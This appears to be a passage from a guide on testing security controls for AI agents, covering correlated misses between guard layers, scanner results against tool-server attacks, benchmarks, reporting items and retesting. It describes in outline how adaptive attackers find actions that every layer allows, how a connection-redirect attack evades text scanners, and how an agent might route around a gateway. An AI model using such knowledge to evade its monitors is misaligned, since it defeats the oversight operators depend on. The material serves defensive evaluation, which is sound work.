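If the control fails closed, a broken policy service would stop the support agent from answering anyone. The company could instead let the agent keep reading tickets and drafting replies during a failure, but hold every email. In either case, testers should restore the service afterwards and repeat the forbidden request to check that the control has recovered.

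### Test layers together

Vendors sometimes multiply the miss rates of separate layers. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 10%, the argument goes, together they miss 1%. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

The last term is the share of attacks missed by layer A that layer B also misses. It equals B's overall miss rate only if the two layers fail independently.

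Yang measured this on 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

| Layers | Separate miss rates | Prediction from multiplying | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) also notes that models from different providers make correlated errors, so using a second judge from another provider doesn't ensure independence. The judges may share a weakness, or some actions may be hard for any judge to classify. Yang could not separate the two explanations. Shared difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the dependence, depending on the measurement.

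The encouraging result for the rule engine and the judge comes from a test without an attacker. An attacker who knows both layers can look for the few actions that both allow, which makes the average miss rate irrelevant.

COPEX reports results for two scanners that use the same guard model. One reads the user's request, and the other reads tool descriptions and results. Without scanning, 80.6% of attacks succeeded. The request scanner alone reduced this to 50.6%, and the other alone reduced it to 53.8%. If the two had worked independently, about 34% of attacks would have succeeded with both running, but the measured figure was 41.2%. One attack redirects the connection to a tool server. It never appears in the text the scanners read, so it succeeded every time in all settings, and a third text scanner would not have stopped it either.

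A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to existing layers. In Yang's study, extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule engine's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals to a human counted as misses, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A much weaker list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own but caught a few that the judges had missed. A company considering another layer should therefore count how many of the attacks missed by its existing layers the new one stops.

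### What to report and when to retest

A buyer can compare two tests only if both reports contain the same basic information.

| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Successes and attempts for each template, with the control on and off, and the upper bound |
| Task utility | Ordinary tasks completed, with the control on and off, and with and without an attack |
| False refusals | Share of legitimate actions that the control blocked |
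| Approval requests | Number per 100 tasks, and how often approvers made the wrong decision |
| Latency | Median and 99th percentile for whole tasks, including guard models, with waits for approval listed separately |
| Versions | Model, harness, control, policy and settings |

The report should also include the safe success rate that Dantas and colleagues prefer.

To record the model's version, testers should save the field that names the model in every response, because their own configuration shows only which model they requested. Yang requested one model for 112 batches of actions, but the provider used a different version for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, that field was the only evidence of the change.

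Changing the model can reverse the effect of guardrails. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that act as control-room operators, one set of guardrails reduced attack success by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini. The same configuration increased attack success by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers suspect that the guardrails relied on agents writing their requests in a recognisable structure, which Claude Haiku 4.5 did less often.

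The company should retest after every update to the model, harness, tools, policy or control. Each time, it can automatically run a short set of tests: the forbidden requests, the failure tests and a sample of the pairs. Adaptive testing takes more effort, so the company might reserve it for a new model, a new tool or a major change to the rules. Computing costs are rarely an obstacle. Running COPEX's 375 trials on a hosted model cost between $2.77 and $21.53 in May 2026, so most of the expense is likely to be the testers' time.

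### What public benchmarks can show

Public benchmarks can help a company choose which products to test, but some run whole agents while others only give a classifier recorded actions to label.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Main use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (2024) | Whole agents | Comparing defences on the same tasks | Few tasks require a change of plan |
| AgentDyn (2026) | Whole agents | Finding defences that block useful work | Weak attacks, and no human approvals |
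| AutoDojo (2026) | Whole agents | Measuring resistance to adaptive attacks | The attacker doesn't know the specific defence |
| COPEX (2026) | Whole agents with MCP servers | Comparing models and scanners on tool-server attacks | Doesn't measure how much ordinary work scanners block |
| TS-Bench (2026) | Guard models, on single tool calls | Comparing classifiers before deployment | No agent reacts to the verdict |
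| ATBench (2026) | Guard models, on complete recordings | Finding harm that develops over several steps | No agent reacts to the verdict |
| StepShield (2026) | Detectors, on recordings labelled step by step | Measuring how early a detector reacts | No agent reacts to the verdict |

Tests on recordings are easy to run and repeat. *UniGuard* (2026) explains that a guard model in ATBench has to consider the available tools, the calls, their results and the agent's final behaviour, as well as the user's request. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes TraceSafe, another 2026 benchmark of this type. But a recording can't show what an agent does after a refusal. The support agent might continue safely, give up on the ticket, or try to reach the data by another route.

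Two papers on guard models address this by also testing them inside running agents. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports classification scores on TS-Bench separately from runs on AgentDojo and two other agent benchmarks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes placing a guard model before each tool call in AgentDojo and measuring both attack success and task utility. A buyer should give results from running agents more weight than classification scores.

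Benchmarks that run whole agents can compare model-level filters with in-process rules on the same tasks. In AutoDojo's tests with GPT-4o-mini, when the user let outside content determine the action, between 46% and 54% of adaptive attacks succeeded against three filters. At most 11% succeeded against Progent and two other systems that restrict tool calls. One of those two, DRIFT, lowered the agent's task completion by 18 percentage points when there was no attack, so the comparison needs to measure both attack success and task completion.

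Proxies are the hardest of the three approaches to judge from these benchmarks. COPEX comes closest to testing them, because its 16 MCP servers communicate over local and network connections, where a gateway could be placed. Its attacks on those connections succeeded 71.4% of the time on average across nine models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 44.3%, but 73.3% of the connection attacks against it succeeded. A control on the network might stop a redirected connection, which choosing a better model can't fix.

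None of the benchmarks in the table measures whether a company's own agent can bypass its gateway. To test that, the company needs a list of the routes the agent could take, a forbidden action to try on each one, and a record of what happened that doesn't come from the gateway.
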